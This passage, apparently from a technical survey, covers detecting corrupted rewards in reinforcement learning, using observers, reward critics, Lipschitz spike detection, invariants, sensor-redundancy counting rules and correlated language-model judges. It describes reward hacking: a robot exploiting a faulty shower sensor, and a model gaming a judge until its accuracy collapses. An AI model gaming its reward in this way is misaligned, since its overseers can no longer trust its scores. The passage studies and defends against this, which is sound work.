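Suppose that the robot stays in one state and earns 10 g per minute, with γ = 0.9. The correct value is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and δ is zero. When the 4 g bias appears, δ is 14 + 90 − 100 = 4. If the algorithm adds half of δ to the value each minute, δ shrinks by 5% per minute, so it halves in about 14 minutes. It reaches zero when the value is 140, which is the correct value for the faulty rewards. Before then, a nonzero error could equally come from a fault, an inexperienced agent or an unpredictable environment. Temporal-difference errors that average zero show only that the values are consistent with the observed rewards, not that those rewards are correct.

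A more serious problem is how the agent uses δ. In *actor-critic* methods, a positive δ makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action. When the household robot first short-circuits its sensor in the shower, δ is large and positive. This is the only time the fault is clearly visible in δ, and the algorithm responds by making the robot more likely to step into the shower again.

### Leaving the suspect sensor out

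The classical remedy is an observer that does not use the suspect sensor, which means setting ℓ to zero in the equations above. The fault then has no effect on the state estimate, so once the initial error has died away, the reward's residual equals f plus noise for as long as the fault lasts.

The table compares three observers for the robot after the counter develops a 4 g bias, ignoring noise. One uses only the counter, with a gain of 0.5. Another uses the counter and the scale, with a gain of 0.25 on each. The last uses only the scale, with a gain of 0.5.

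| Minute after the fault | Counter's residual, counter only | Counter's residual, both sensors | Scale's residual, both sensors | Counter's residual, scale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | −1.75 | 4 |
| Eventually | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

When the observer uses both sensors, its estimate settles at 12 g, halfway between the readings of the biased counter and the working scale. The residuals show that the sensors disagree, but they are equal in size and so don't show which sensor is wrong. When the observer uses only the scale, the full 4 g bias appears in the counter's residual. With noise, the average of this residual over 100 minutes has a standard deviation of about 0.14 g, so even a bias of 0.5 g would be detectable.

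The remedy works only if the remaining sensors' readings are enough to determine c x, the quantity the reward sensor is supposed to measure, and the conversion from those readings to c x is free of the fault. Suppose a technician calibrates the scale by adjusting it until it agrees with the counter. If the lens was already scratched, both instruments will report 14 g and the residual will be zero. The calibration has copied the counter's bias into the scale, and a reward model would learn the bias in the same way.

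Even when both conditions hold, a scale that reads 4 g too low produces the same residual as a counter that reads 4 g too high. The disagreement persists if the observer excludes the counter, but the agent needs further sources to tell which of the two is faulty.

### The distributional reward critic

Some methods try to recover the true reward from corrupted rewards alone. Their success depends on what the corruption leaves intact. In 2018, Romoff and colleagues trained a network to predict the average observed reward and gave the agent this prediction in place of the raw reward. The method reduces noise but not systematic error, and it assumes that the corruption does not change which policy is best.

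Wang and colleagues (2020) dealt with rewards that take a few separate values. Their method starts from a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities that the sensor reports each value when another is correct, and inverts it to cancel the errors on average. Suppose a *checker*, a program or model that grades an agent's output, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It wrongly accepts a fraction a of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of the right ones. The corrected reward is

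(R̂ − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the agent receives about 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. These rewards average exactly 1 over right answers and 0 over wrong ones.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) describes a method designed to work for continuous rewards without the confusion matrix. The method divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a network, the critic, to predict the probability that the observed reward will fall into each one, given the state, the action and the next state. It then shifts each new reward by the distance from the interval it fell into to the critic's most probable interval, and the agent learns from the shifted reward. The training penalty is larger for predictions that miss by several intervals, which prevents the critic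 from ignoring rare high rewards early in training.

Using the most likely interval has a clear advantage over averaging. Suppose there are six intervals and the true reward is in the lowest, but 30% of the readings are spread evenly over the other five. The average reading is then 0.9 intervals too high, and more data won't change that. The most common reading is still correct, so the critic can remove the error.

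Chen and colleagues tested the critic on four simulated robots, using three different numbers of intervals and corrupting 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the rewards. It achieved the best true reward or came within 5% of it in 44 of the 48 settings, while the best earlier method did so in 11. This version of the critic knew the range of rewards and the number of intervals, but a second version that estimated both during training also succeeded in 44 settings. The second version was also best or nearly best in 10 of 12 comparisons with other kinds of noise, against 7 for the method of Romoff and colleagues. However, when random values between −1 and 1 replaced some of the rewards of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the second version scored 2,332 on average, while an ordinary learning algorithm with no correction scored 2,779.

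The critic also has to adapt during training, because rewards rise as the agent improves. With clean rewards, the agent scored 2,698 on HalfCheetah when the program estimated the range of rewards from the latest 20 rounds of training, but only 1,668 when it used all past rounds. Fast adaptation is a disadvantage if the sensor fails midway, because the program also adapts to the false rewards.

These results apply to sensors that give the correct reading more often than any particular wrong one. Chen and colleagues also assume that states with the same true reward have the same distribution of readings. The shower violates both assumptions. Its sensor reads 1 every time, so the critic learns that 1 is the most likely reading and leaves the reward unchanged. In the experiments, the corruption was random, and the agent could not find a state where the sensor was always wrong in its favour.

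Later work has applied similar corrections to training language models. *GRPO* is a training method that scores several answers to the same question and compares them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the error rates of an existing reward model and corrects the training updates for them. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 points on programming, compared with the same reward models without correction. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) adds this type of correction to the training of agents that operate a computer and are rewarded by an automatic evaluator.

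A checker's error rates cannot be determined from its verdicts alone. If a checker accepts 45% of an agent's answers, the checker may be perfect and the agent right 45% of the time, or the checker may have the error rates from the example above and the agent may be right half the time. *CleanRM* (2026) allows the error rate to vary from one answer to another and estimates it using a small number of clean ratings. Like the robot's scale, these ratings come from a source that the fault has not reached. The paper acknowledges that they can be expensive to obtain in some fields.

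### Agents that reject surprising observations

The closest learned counterpart to an observer is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which sensor data to ignore. Most of its experiments use DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences of events the model generates.

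At each step, DreamerV3 forms two probability distributions over a compressed description of the present, z. One depends only on the agent's memory of the past, h, while the other also uses the new sensor data, x. The difference between them is the *surprise*:

KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Surprise measures how much the new data change the estimate, so it plays a similar role to a Kalman filter's innovation. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise rose as they added more noise to the sensors.

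An agent with several sensors can look for the subset that produces the least surprise and act on that subset alone. Zollicoffer and colleagues randomly hid sensors during training so that the world model could cope with missing data. Trying every subset would take too long for an agent with many sensors, but a faster search performed about as well. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, flickering brightness or delays, and always left at least one intact. As more sensors failed, an ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that selected its sensors lost much less. Delays hurt all the methods. A delayed camera still shows a realistic street, so its images may not look wrong enough to be excluded.

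An agent with only one sensor has to choose between its data and its predictions. In this version, the world model tries to reconstruct each image, and the agent rejects the image if the reconstruction error exceeds a limit set five standard deviations from the normal average. It then acts on the world model's predictions until it accepts an image again, when it realigns its memory with what it sees. This temporarily excludes the suspect sensor and keeps bad data from altering the agent's estimate of its surroundings, but the predictions drift away from reality while the agent is rejecting images.

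Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried rejection on Cosmos, a model that generates video, using input videos with 75% corruption. The average quality score of its output rose from 0.755 to 0.810. For glare, the score rose more, from 0.726 to 0.809.

All of these tests concern faulty observations, not faulty rewards. DreamerV3's surprise calculation does not include rewards. A separate part of its network predicts them and is trained to match the rewards it receives. In the shower, the household robot's camera shows nothing unusual, so the surprise may be low even though the reward is false. If this happens during training, the reward predictor learns to predict the false value.

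The faults in the experiments also appeared only after training, so the world model learned from fault-free data. A designer could add the reward to the sensor data and test it for surprise too, but would first need to train the world model on rewards known to be correct. Otherwise, the least surprising reward would be the one that best matched the faulty rewards the model had learned.

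## Finding corrupt states from the expected shape of the reward

Calculating a residual requires a prediction from another sensor or from a model built on uncorrupted rewards. An agent with neither can still look for isolated peaks in the observed reward if its designer knows that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states.

The evidence here comes from neighbouring states rather than repeated visits to the same state. Repeated visits do help when faults occur at random. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), each reward has a small probability ε of being replaced by an adversary. The learner collects a batch of readings for each state and action, limits the extreme ones and averages the result. When only rewards are corrupt, the remaining error is of order √ε, the best possible dependence on ε in the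 worst case. Averaging repeated readings does not help in the household robot's shower, where every reading is false.

### The Lipschitz condition

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, add a distance d(x, y) between states to the CRMDP. They assume that for every pair of states,

|Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

This is a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast the true reward can change. The distance is in units of reward, so a designer who doubles every reward must double the distances too.

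Observed rewards can break the condition. The *number of Lipschitz violations* of a state x is the number of states y for which

|R̂(x) − R̂(y)| > d(x, y)

Another measure, the *total Lipschitz violation*, adds up the sizes of the violations:

TLV(x) = Σ_y max{0, |R̂(x) − R̂(y)| − d(x, y)}

The paper has "min" where this formula has "max". That must be a misprint, because "min" would add up the pairs that obey the condition instead of those that violate it.

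Mancuso and colleagues call a CRMDP *spiky* if at least one state is sound, the true reward satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and every corrupt state has more violations against the sound states alone than any sound state has against all states.

The requirement that corrupt states have more violations excludes the mirror world of the No Free Lunch theorem. If the sensor is accurate in the original world, no reading in the mirror world differs enough from its neighbours to count as a violation. Smoothness alone would not exclude the mirror world, because the true reward changes just as fast there as in the original.

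### The algorithm on a small grid

Mancuso and colleagues test their method on a grid of 25 cells. The agent starts in E5 and moves up, down, left or right one cell at a time. The numbers are observed rewards, with the true reward in brackets where the two differ.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 (6) |
| B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
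| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 11 (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The distance between two cells is the number of moves from one to the other. Cell A5 shows 11 and B5, one move away, shows 6. The difference of 5 is larger than the distance of 1, so this pair is a violation. The start cell E5 also shows 6 and is four moves from A5, so that pair is a violation too. A5 and E1, the two corrupt corners, have eight violations each. Sound cells never conflict with each other, so their only violations are with these corners. The start cell has two, fourteen other sound cells have one each, and the remaining eight have none.

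The algorithm has three steps:

1. Count each cell's violations against the whole grid and sort the cells from most to fewest. A5 and E1 come first.
2. Go down the list and recount each cell's violations, leaving out cells already marked as corrupt. If any remain, mark the cell. A5 and E1 still have eight each, so the algorithm marks both.
3. Stop at the first cell that has none left. This is the start cell, because both of its violations involved the corners.

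Without the recount, the algorithm would also mark fifteen uncorrupted cells as corrupt. Mancuso and colleagues prove that it finds exactly the corrupt states in any finite spiky CRMDP.

### Replacing a suspect reward by its lower bound

Once the agent knows which states are sound, it can calculate the lowest true reward that a corrupt state could have:

lb(x) = max over sound y of [Ṙ(y) − d(x, y)]

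For A5, the neighbour A4 gives a lower bound of 7 − 1 = 6, and no other cell gives a higher one. The agent therefore learns from a reward of 6 in A5 rather than 11. Adding the distance instead and taking the minimum gives an upper bound of 7. The true reward of 6 happens to equal the lower bound.

Using the lower bound is safe if we also assume that some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. Replacing the corrupt rewards with their lower bounds leaves that policy's total reward unchanged and never overstates any other policy's total, so any policy that is best under the lower bounds is also best under the true rewards. Mancuso and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that an agent able to ask a supervisor for a few true rewards could use the gap between the two bounds to choose the queries that would most reduce its possible regret.

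### Results on two grids

Mancuso and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on this grid and on a harder one. The harder grid also shows a false 11 in B3 and C2, and the best route to A1 must cross one of them.

| Agent | True reward per episode, both grids | Episodes needed, first grid | Episodes needed, harder grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, corrupt rewards | 48 | 5,421 | 4,194 |
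| Ordinary, clean rewards | 64 | 31,410 | 45,310 |
| Detecting, clean rewards | 64 | 32,250 | 51,750 |
| Detecting, corrupt rewards | 64 | 57,000 | 94,380 |

The ordinary agent went straight to a corrupt corner and stayed there. It observed a total reward of 73 but earned only 48. These totals fit an eight-step episode with three rewards of 6 on the way to the corner, followed by five false readings of 11. The detecting agent earned 64, as much as an agent that received clean rewards, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes on the first grid and 2.1 times as many on the second. Mancuso and colleagues think it needed more episodes mainly because good and bad policies differ less in reward in this setting, and they warn that the episode counts are noisy.

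The optimality guarantee does not cover the harder grid, because no optimal policy avoids the corrupt cells. The method still worked because the lower bounds were exact where it mattered. B2 shows 9, so the bound for B3 is 8, which is also its true reward under the rule that generates the grid. (The paper's diagram prints 6.)

In these experiments, the agent ran the algorithm on each trajectory (the sequence of states in one episode) rather than on the whole grid at once, and kept a growing list of corrupt states. This is reliable only if corrupt states have the most violations within every trajectory. If a trajectory contained only A5 and B5, each would have one violation, and the agent could not tell from the count which was corrupt.

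### When the shape misleads

A false peak can escape detection if its sides are gentle enough. Suppose that every cell in a corridor has a true reward of 5, but the sensor shows

5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5

Neighbouring readings differ by 1, so there are no violations, and an agent that maximises reward heads for the middle. A constant bias over the whole corridor also causes no violations, so it goes undetected.

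A large patch with sharp edges is worse, because it can make the algorithm blame the sound states. Suppose that a corridor has six cells, again with a true reward of 5, and that the sensor shows

5, 5, 11, 11, 11, 11

Each sound cell conflicts with four corrupt ones, while each corrupt cell conflicts with only two sound ones. The algorithm marks the two sound cells as corrupt, finds no further violations and stops. It then replaces their correct rewards with 9 and 10, calculated from the false readings.

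Smoothness offers limited protection against an adversary that can choose where to place its errors. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses from a continuous range of options whose true rewards satisfy a known Lipschitz condition. The adversary sees each choice before it changes the reward, and its changes over T rounds add up to at most C. In the worst case, every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

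C^(1/(z+1)) T^(z/(z+1))

even if it knows C. The number z, the *zooming dimension*, describes how many small regions it takes to cover the nearly best options. When z is 1, the expression is √(CT), so a budget of 100 over 10,000 rounds costs about 1,000 in regret, up to a constant factor.

The method also fails when the true reward changes abruptly, as in the many tasks that give a reward only at the goal. If a delivery robot earns 10 at the right door and 0 everywhere else, the door conflicts with every cell fewer than ten moves away. The algorithm marks the door as corrupt and replaces its reward with 0 − 1 = −1, so the robot learns to avoid it.

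Even when the true reward is smooth, the result depends on the choice of distance. If each move in the grid counted as a distance of 5, the corners would have no violations. If it counted as 0.5, sound neighbours that show 10 and 9 would conflict. Mancuso and colleagues hope that future agents will learn the distance from their own experience. One established candidate is the *bisimulation metric*, which *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines by the equation

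d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ W(x, y, a) ]

where W measures how far apart the states that follow x and y are. The distance includes the difference in rewards, and W is never negative. If an agent calculates this distance from observed rewards, those rewards can therefore never violate the Lipschitz condition, however corrupt they are.

All three problems arise when the method is applied to language models. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) assume that the true rewards of two answers at a distance δ differ by at most Lδ, for some constant L. If a reward model's scores for the two differ by more than that, its comparison of them is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which score to correct. Their method therefore steers training away from sharp peaks in the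 reward instead of trying to find the faulty scores. It does this by penalising large gradients, which measure how strongly the expected reward responds to small changes in the policy.

In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, with another small model as the judge. Without any penalty, the trained model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as it learned to raise the judge's score instead of answering correctly. With the gradient penalty, accuracy instead rose to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% under a standard penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers acknowledge that distance is difficult to define for text and that the true reward in mathematics may change abruptly, since only one answer is right. They also warn that the penalty could favour a broad, flat region of wrong scores, although they did not see this happen.

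### Physical invariants in simulators

A Lipschitz condition only limits how much rewards can differ, whereas an *invariant* is an exact relation that sound data always satisfy. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses invariants to find errors in the programs that simulate an agent's environment. Its test systems include Acrobot, a pendulum with two links, and Reacher, a robot arm with two joints. Some of the invariants are always zero, such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 for a joint angle θ. Others stay constant during a run, such as the energy of a pendulum with no friction or motor.

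They injected fifteen faults and calculated a residual for each invariant. The pattern of broken invariants helps to locate the fault:

| Fault | Invariants that break |
|---|---|
| Acrobot's second link has a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0 | Energy |
| Acrobot's cos θ₁ is 2% too large | The identity for θ₁, and energy |
| Acrobot's sin θ₁ and cos θ₂ are swapped | The identities for both angles, and energy |
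| Reacher's second link has a length of 0.13 instead of 0.11 | Both equations for the fingertip's position |

Without observation noise, the method detected all fifteen faults, identified the right invariants each time and raised no false alarms on two healthy simulators. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, it detected and localised twelve. A simpler test, which started a healthy and a suspect simulator from identical conditions and compared their outputs, detected all fifteen with and without noise. The invariants therefore improved localisation but not detection. This improvement came from having the list of invariants, since a standard statistical test given the same residuals localised fourteen of the fifteen faults.

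Localisation here means identifying the broken relation, which often leaves several possible causes, since nine of the fifteen faults break only the energy invariant. A second stage fits the physical constants to the data to find which one is wrong. It identified the faulty constant in all seven faults of this type without noise, but in only two with noise.

The method requires a trusted list of invariants, and a simulator can satisfy them all and still be wrong. For example, a simulator frozen in one valid position would pass because its energy never changes. Some systems also have no suitable invariants. The search found none for HalfCheetah or a similar simulated robot, Hopper, because motors, friction and contact with the ground rule out exact invariants.

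### Invariants for rewards

None of the fifteen faults was in a reward. The laws of physics restrict how a pendulum moves, but a designer can choose almost any function of its motion as the reward. A useful reward invariant would have to hold for the true reward under every policy, or a change in the agent's behaviour could cause a false alarm. It would also have to stop holding when the sensor fails, and the designer would need to get it from a trusted specification, not from the suspect rewards.

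One family of rewards has an exact invariant. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, analyse rewards of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state. When an agent adds up these rewards along a route, the potentials in the middle cancel. The total depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps.

Suppose a robot's reward is the height it gains at each step, with no discounting. The rewards on any walk that ends where it began must then add up to zero. If the sensor adds 0.1 m to every step, a 20-step loop gives a total of 2 m, which reveals the fault without a second sensor. Comparing two routes with the same number of steps would not reveal it, because the bias adds the same amount to both.

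However, a reward with this invariant may give the agent no reason to prefer one route to another. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, every endless route from the same starting state earns the same total, −Φ(s₀). Jenner and colleagues show the converse, that any reward with this property must come from a potential. In a task that ends, the total can still depend on the final state. Otherwise, designers add potential-based rewards to speed up learning from another reward, which defines the goal and is not covered by the invariant.

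One plausible invariant for a reward model that scores text is that answers with the same meaning should receive similar scores. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 28 kinds of change to questions and answers, including paraphrases and typing errors. In the original mathematics problems, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. Swapping these formats reduced a leading reward model's accuracy at choosing the correct answer from over 95% to 73%.

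This invariant is only approximate, because a change of wording can also make an answer clearer or less polite. A model can also satisfy it without being accurate, by giving every answer the same score. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, changes in wording reduced its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6, but its accuracy on the unchanged comparisons fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

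## How many independent sources are needed to detect and to locate a fault

Two conflicting scores from a reward model don't show which one is wrong. But the cleaning robot has three estimates of the same quantity, from its dust counter, scale and motor model, and the pattern of disagreement among them can indicate which one is faulty.

### Fault signatures

Three sources give three pairwise residuals. The *signature* of a fault is the set of residuals it moves away from zero. In this table, 1 means the residual exceeds its threshold and 0 means it does not.

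| Faulty source | Counter − scale | Counter − model | Scale − model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Motor model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is different, so a monitor can isolate any single fault. The earlier hourly averages were 14 g for the counter, 10.1 g for the scale and 9.9 g for the model. The residuals are therefore 3.9 g between counter and scale, 4.1 g between counter and model, and 0.2 g between scale and model. With a threshold of 1 g, only the two residuals that involve the counter are too large, which matches the counter's row.

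Without the motor model, only the first column remains. It shows 1 whether the counter or the scale is faulty, so two sources can reveal a fault but not locate it.

The table also works only if one source fails at a time. Suppose the counter reads 4 g too high and the scale 3 g too low. The residuals are 7, 4 and −3 g, so all three exceed the threshold. This pattern matches no row, and any other pair of faulty sources could produce it. If the counter and the scale both read 4 g too high, the residuals are 0, 4 and 4 g, which match the row for a faulty motor model even though the motor model is the only source that is right.

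### The counting rule

Suppose several sources report the same quantity without noise, and at most q of them are wrong. The wrong ones may report anything, including the same false value.

To notice a fault, q + 1 sources are enough. At least one of them is right, so any wrong source disagrees with it.

An agent needs 2q + 1 sources to locate up to q faulty ones and recover the correct value. At least q + 1 sources are then right and report the same value, while at most q can agree on a false one. The majority value is therefore correct, and any source that reports a different value is faulty. With only 2q sources, half might report 10 g and the other half 14 g. Either value could be correct, because exactly q sources would be faulty in both cases.

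If at most one source can be faulty, detecting a fault takes two independent sources and locating it takes three. If up to two can be faulty, detecting a fault takes three sources and locating the faulty ones takes five.

The same rule applies to *error-correcting codes*, which protect data sent over unreliable lines. A code permits only certain messages, called codewords, and any two codewords differ in at least d places, where d is the code's minimum *Hamming distance*. Fewer than d errors cannot turn one codeword into another, so the receiver can detect up to d − 1 errors. If there are fewer than d/2 errors, the receiver can recover the original message by choosing the nearest codeword.

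For three sources that measure the same thing, the codewords are triples such as (10, 10, 10) and (14, 14, 14), and d is 3. The readings (14, 10, 10) are one change away from the first triple and two away from the second, so the nearest codeword gives 10 g. Three sources can therefore detect two faults or correct one, but not both. A monitor that corrects (14, 14, 10) to 14 g is wrong if the first two sources are faulty, so the designer has to decide beforehand how many faults are plausible.

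Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove in *On Redundant Observability* that, in general, a system can correct q errors exactly when it can detect 2q. If two different states could each explain the readings with at most q errors, then changing at most 2q readings would turn a fault-free record of one state into a fault-free record of the other, and no test of the readings could detect the change.

### Sensors that measure different things

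Most machines have sensors that measure different parts of the state, rather than several copies of each instrument, and a model connects the readings over time. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a linear system *s-sparse observable* if the remaining sensors still determine its state after any s are removed. They prove that an estimator can always recover the state despite s corrupt sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

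Their proof compares two candidate states that fit the same readings, each with its own set of at most s corrupt sensors. Together, the two sets contain at most 2s sensors. The other sensors are sound in both cases, so their readings fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two candidates must be the same.

No estimator can therefore guarantee recovery once half or more of the sensors are corrupt, because removing 2s sensors would leave none. Shoukry and Tabuada note that earlier work found this limit, and later papers trace it to Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi.

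*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) restates the condition in terms of error-correcting codes, treating each sensor's whole record as one symbol of a message. If θ is the largest number of sensors that can be removed, whichever ones they are, with the rest still determining the state, then the records of two different states differ in at least θ + 1 symbols. The system can therefore detect up to θ corrupt sensors and correct fewer than (θ + 1)/2.

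The number of sensors alone doesn't determine how many faults a system can correct. Mishra and colleagues give an example with five sensors, any two of which determine the state, so θ is 3. Five copies of one instrument could correct two faults, but this system can correct only one. Suppose two sensors are corrupt, and the first sensor's record fits two possible states, the records of sensors 2 and 3 fit only one of them, and the records of sensors 4 and 5 fit only the other. Either pair could be the corrupt one, so the records don't determine which state is correct.

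Nyberg's inverted pendulum is an extreme case because no other sensor can replace the one that measures the position of the base. Its θ is 0, so the system cannot guarantee that it will detect even a single arbitrary fault.

Noise complicates the comparison because it makes even healthy sensors disagree. Mishra and colleagues run a Kalman filter on each group of sensors and check over a long period whether the group's members agree with the resulting estimate. When they simulated five sensors, two of them corrupt, and tested all ten groups of three, only the group with no corrupt sensors passed. With 15 sensors and five possible faults, there are 3,003 groups to test. A logic solver that learned which sensors conflicted made that search about ten times faster.

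Noise can also mask a small fault, but Lee and colleagues bound the error that such a fault can cause. Suppose three instruments measure the same quantity with noise of at most 1 g each, at most one of them is faulty, and the monitor compares each reading with the average of all three. By their theorem, a difference above 1.73 g means that one instrument is faulty. If all three differences are smaller, a fault may still be present, but the average is within 2.73 g of the true value.

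All of these results need a limit on the number of corrupt sensors. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, show why by counting equations and unknowns. Three sensors that each take 100 readings of a constant quantity provide 300 equations, but there are 301 unknowns, because the quantity is unknown and each reading may contain an error. Every additional reading, whether from the same sensors or a new one, adds one equation and one unknown, so without some limit on the errors, the unknowns will always outnumber the equations.

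### A method for more than half the sensors

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, reports recovering a system's state when most of its sensors are corrupt. In one simulated system, the method found the exact starting state even though four of the six sensors were corrupt.

Liu's first theorem requires only s-sparse observability, half the redundancy that Shoukry and Tabuada require. The estimator leaves out each possible set of s sensors in turn and calculates a state from the rest. One of these sets contains every corrupt sensor, so the true state must be among the results. Liu therefore calls the state correctable, but accepts that nobody can identify it if it appears only once.

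The estimator next leaves out s + 1 sensors at a time. If the remaining sensors still determine the state, the true state appears at least twice on the list of candidates, so the estimator looks for a repeated result. In the simulation, two of the six candidates matched.

The search works only if no false result from the corrupt sensors repeats as often as the correct one. In Liu's example, the four corrupt sensors had unrelated errors. Two were offsets of about 2,000 and 3,000, and the other two were waves of different sizes. Similarly, six gauges that measure the same dust might read 3, 7, 10, 10, 16 and 25 g, where the repeated value is correct. But if all four faulty gauges read 14 g, the search would choose 14 g.

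This extra assumption reduces the gauges needed from 2q + 1 to q + 2, because two sound gauges are enough if no two faulty ones agree. Liu also gives a condition under which the method succeeds whatever the corrupt sensors report. That condition can hold only if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupt, so 2q + 1 are still needed when faulty ones can agree.

A second method in the paper removes candidates that don't follow the system's equations from one moment to the next. This can eliminate candidates with erratic errors, but one with a constant bias may pass. For example, if the true dust rate is a steady 10 g per minute, a counter that shows 14 g every minute is just as steady, so this method may not detect the error.

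Liu argues that an attacker would find it very hard to create a consistent false result, since this requires detailed knowledge of the system and control of the right sensors. This argument is reasonable for an outsider who tampers with separate instruments, but less reassuring for accidental faults, because a single broken part can make several instruments wrong in the same way.

### Decoupled feedback

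An agent with one reward channel can still obtain several sources through decoupled feedback, which lets it receive reports about the same state while in different states. As Everitt and colleagues define it, an agent in state s receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and a report of that state's reward, R̂_s(s′). The report is blank if s′ cannot be observed from s.

They see this structure in several existing methods. A supervisor may occasionally carefully evaluate a situation, or a story may describe an action's consequences and how people judge them. A supervisor's own choices also give information about the states they lead to.

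Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. At most q places are corrupt, and all reports received elsewhere are correct. They illustrate the benefit with two states, such as the hall and kitchen from the earlier example, where the agent knows that at most one room is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports received in the hall (hall, kitchen) | Reports received in the kitchen (hall, kitchen) | Possible true rewards (hall, kitchen) |
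|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, blank | blank, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would mean that the reports in both rooms were wrong, and the agent has ruled that out. Two rooms are enough here because the reports agree. If the agent were told in the hall that the kitchen was worth 1 and in the kitchen that it was worth 0, it would know that one room was corrupt but not which one.

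Theorem 19 in the paper gives the general result that the agent can learn the complete true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state, it can receive reports about that state either in a safe place or in more than 2q places. The second option applies the counting rule with places as the sources. A safe place needs no vote because the designer has guaranteed that its reports are correct.

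The proof lets the agent wander at random until it has received every available report, and bounds the expected time by

4D |A|^(2D) |S|³

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. For ten rooms, four actions and a D of 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that planned its route could be much faster, but the theorem needs only a finite number. A further theorem shows that under these conditions the corruption-aware agent's average regret per step falls to zero. Without decoupled feedback, it could stay at 1 − 1/n forever.

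However, the condition is about the number of places, and the same person may supply the reports in all of them. If a supervisor mistakenly believes that standing in the shower is useful work, the agent will hear the same wrong evaluation in every room. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits sensory errors better than mistaken evaluations. They also accept that, without such assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every place is consistently corrupt.

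### Common-mode faults

The supervisor's mistake is a *common-mode fault*, a single cause that corrupts several sources in the same way. The cleaning robot would have one if its counter and scale shared a voltage supply that made both read 4 g too high. The residual between them would stay at zero, and the signature table would wrongly indicate a fault in the motor model.

The counting rule still holds if the designer counts the supply failure as two faulty sources. Then q is 2, and the robot needs five sources instead of three. But the designer can do this only for shared causes that someone has thought of. To discover dependence from other causes, the designer has to compare the sources' errors on cases where the correct answer is known.

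*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) made this comparison for language models that act as judges. The panel contained nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges.

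If n sources have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of one source's error. Independent errors would give σ²/n. The correlated sources are therefore worth only

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Kohli calls this the number of effective votes. In the main test, the mean correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better. This is closer to the work of a reward sensor. The correlation there was 0.44, so the panel had

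9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99

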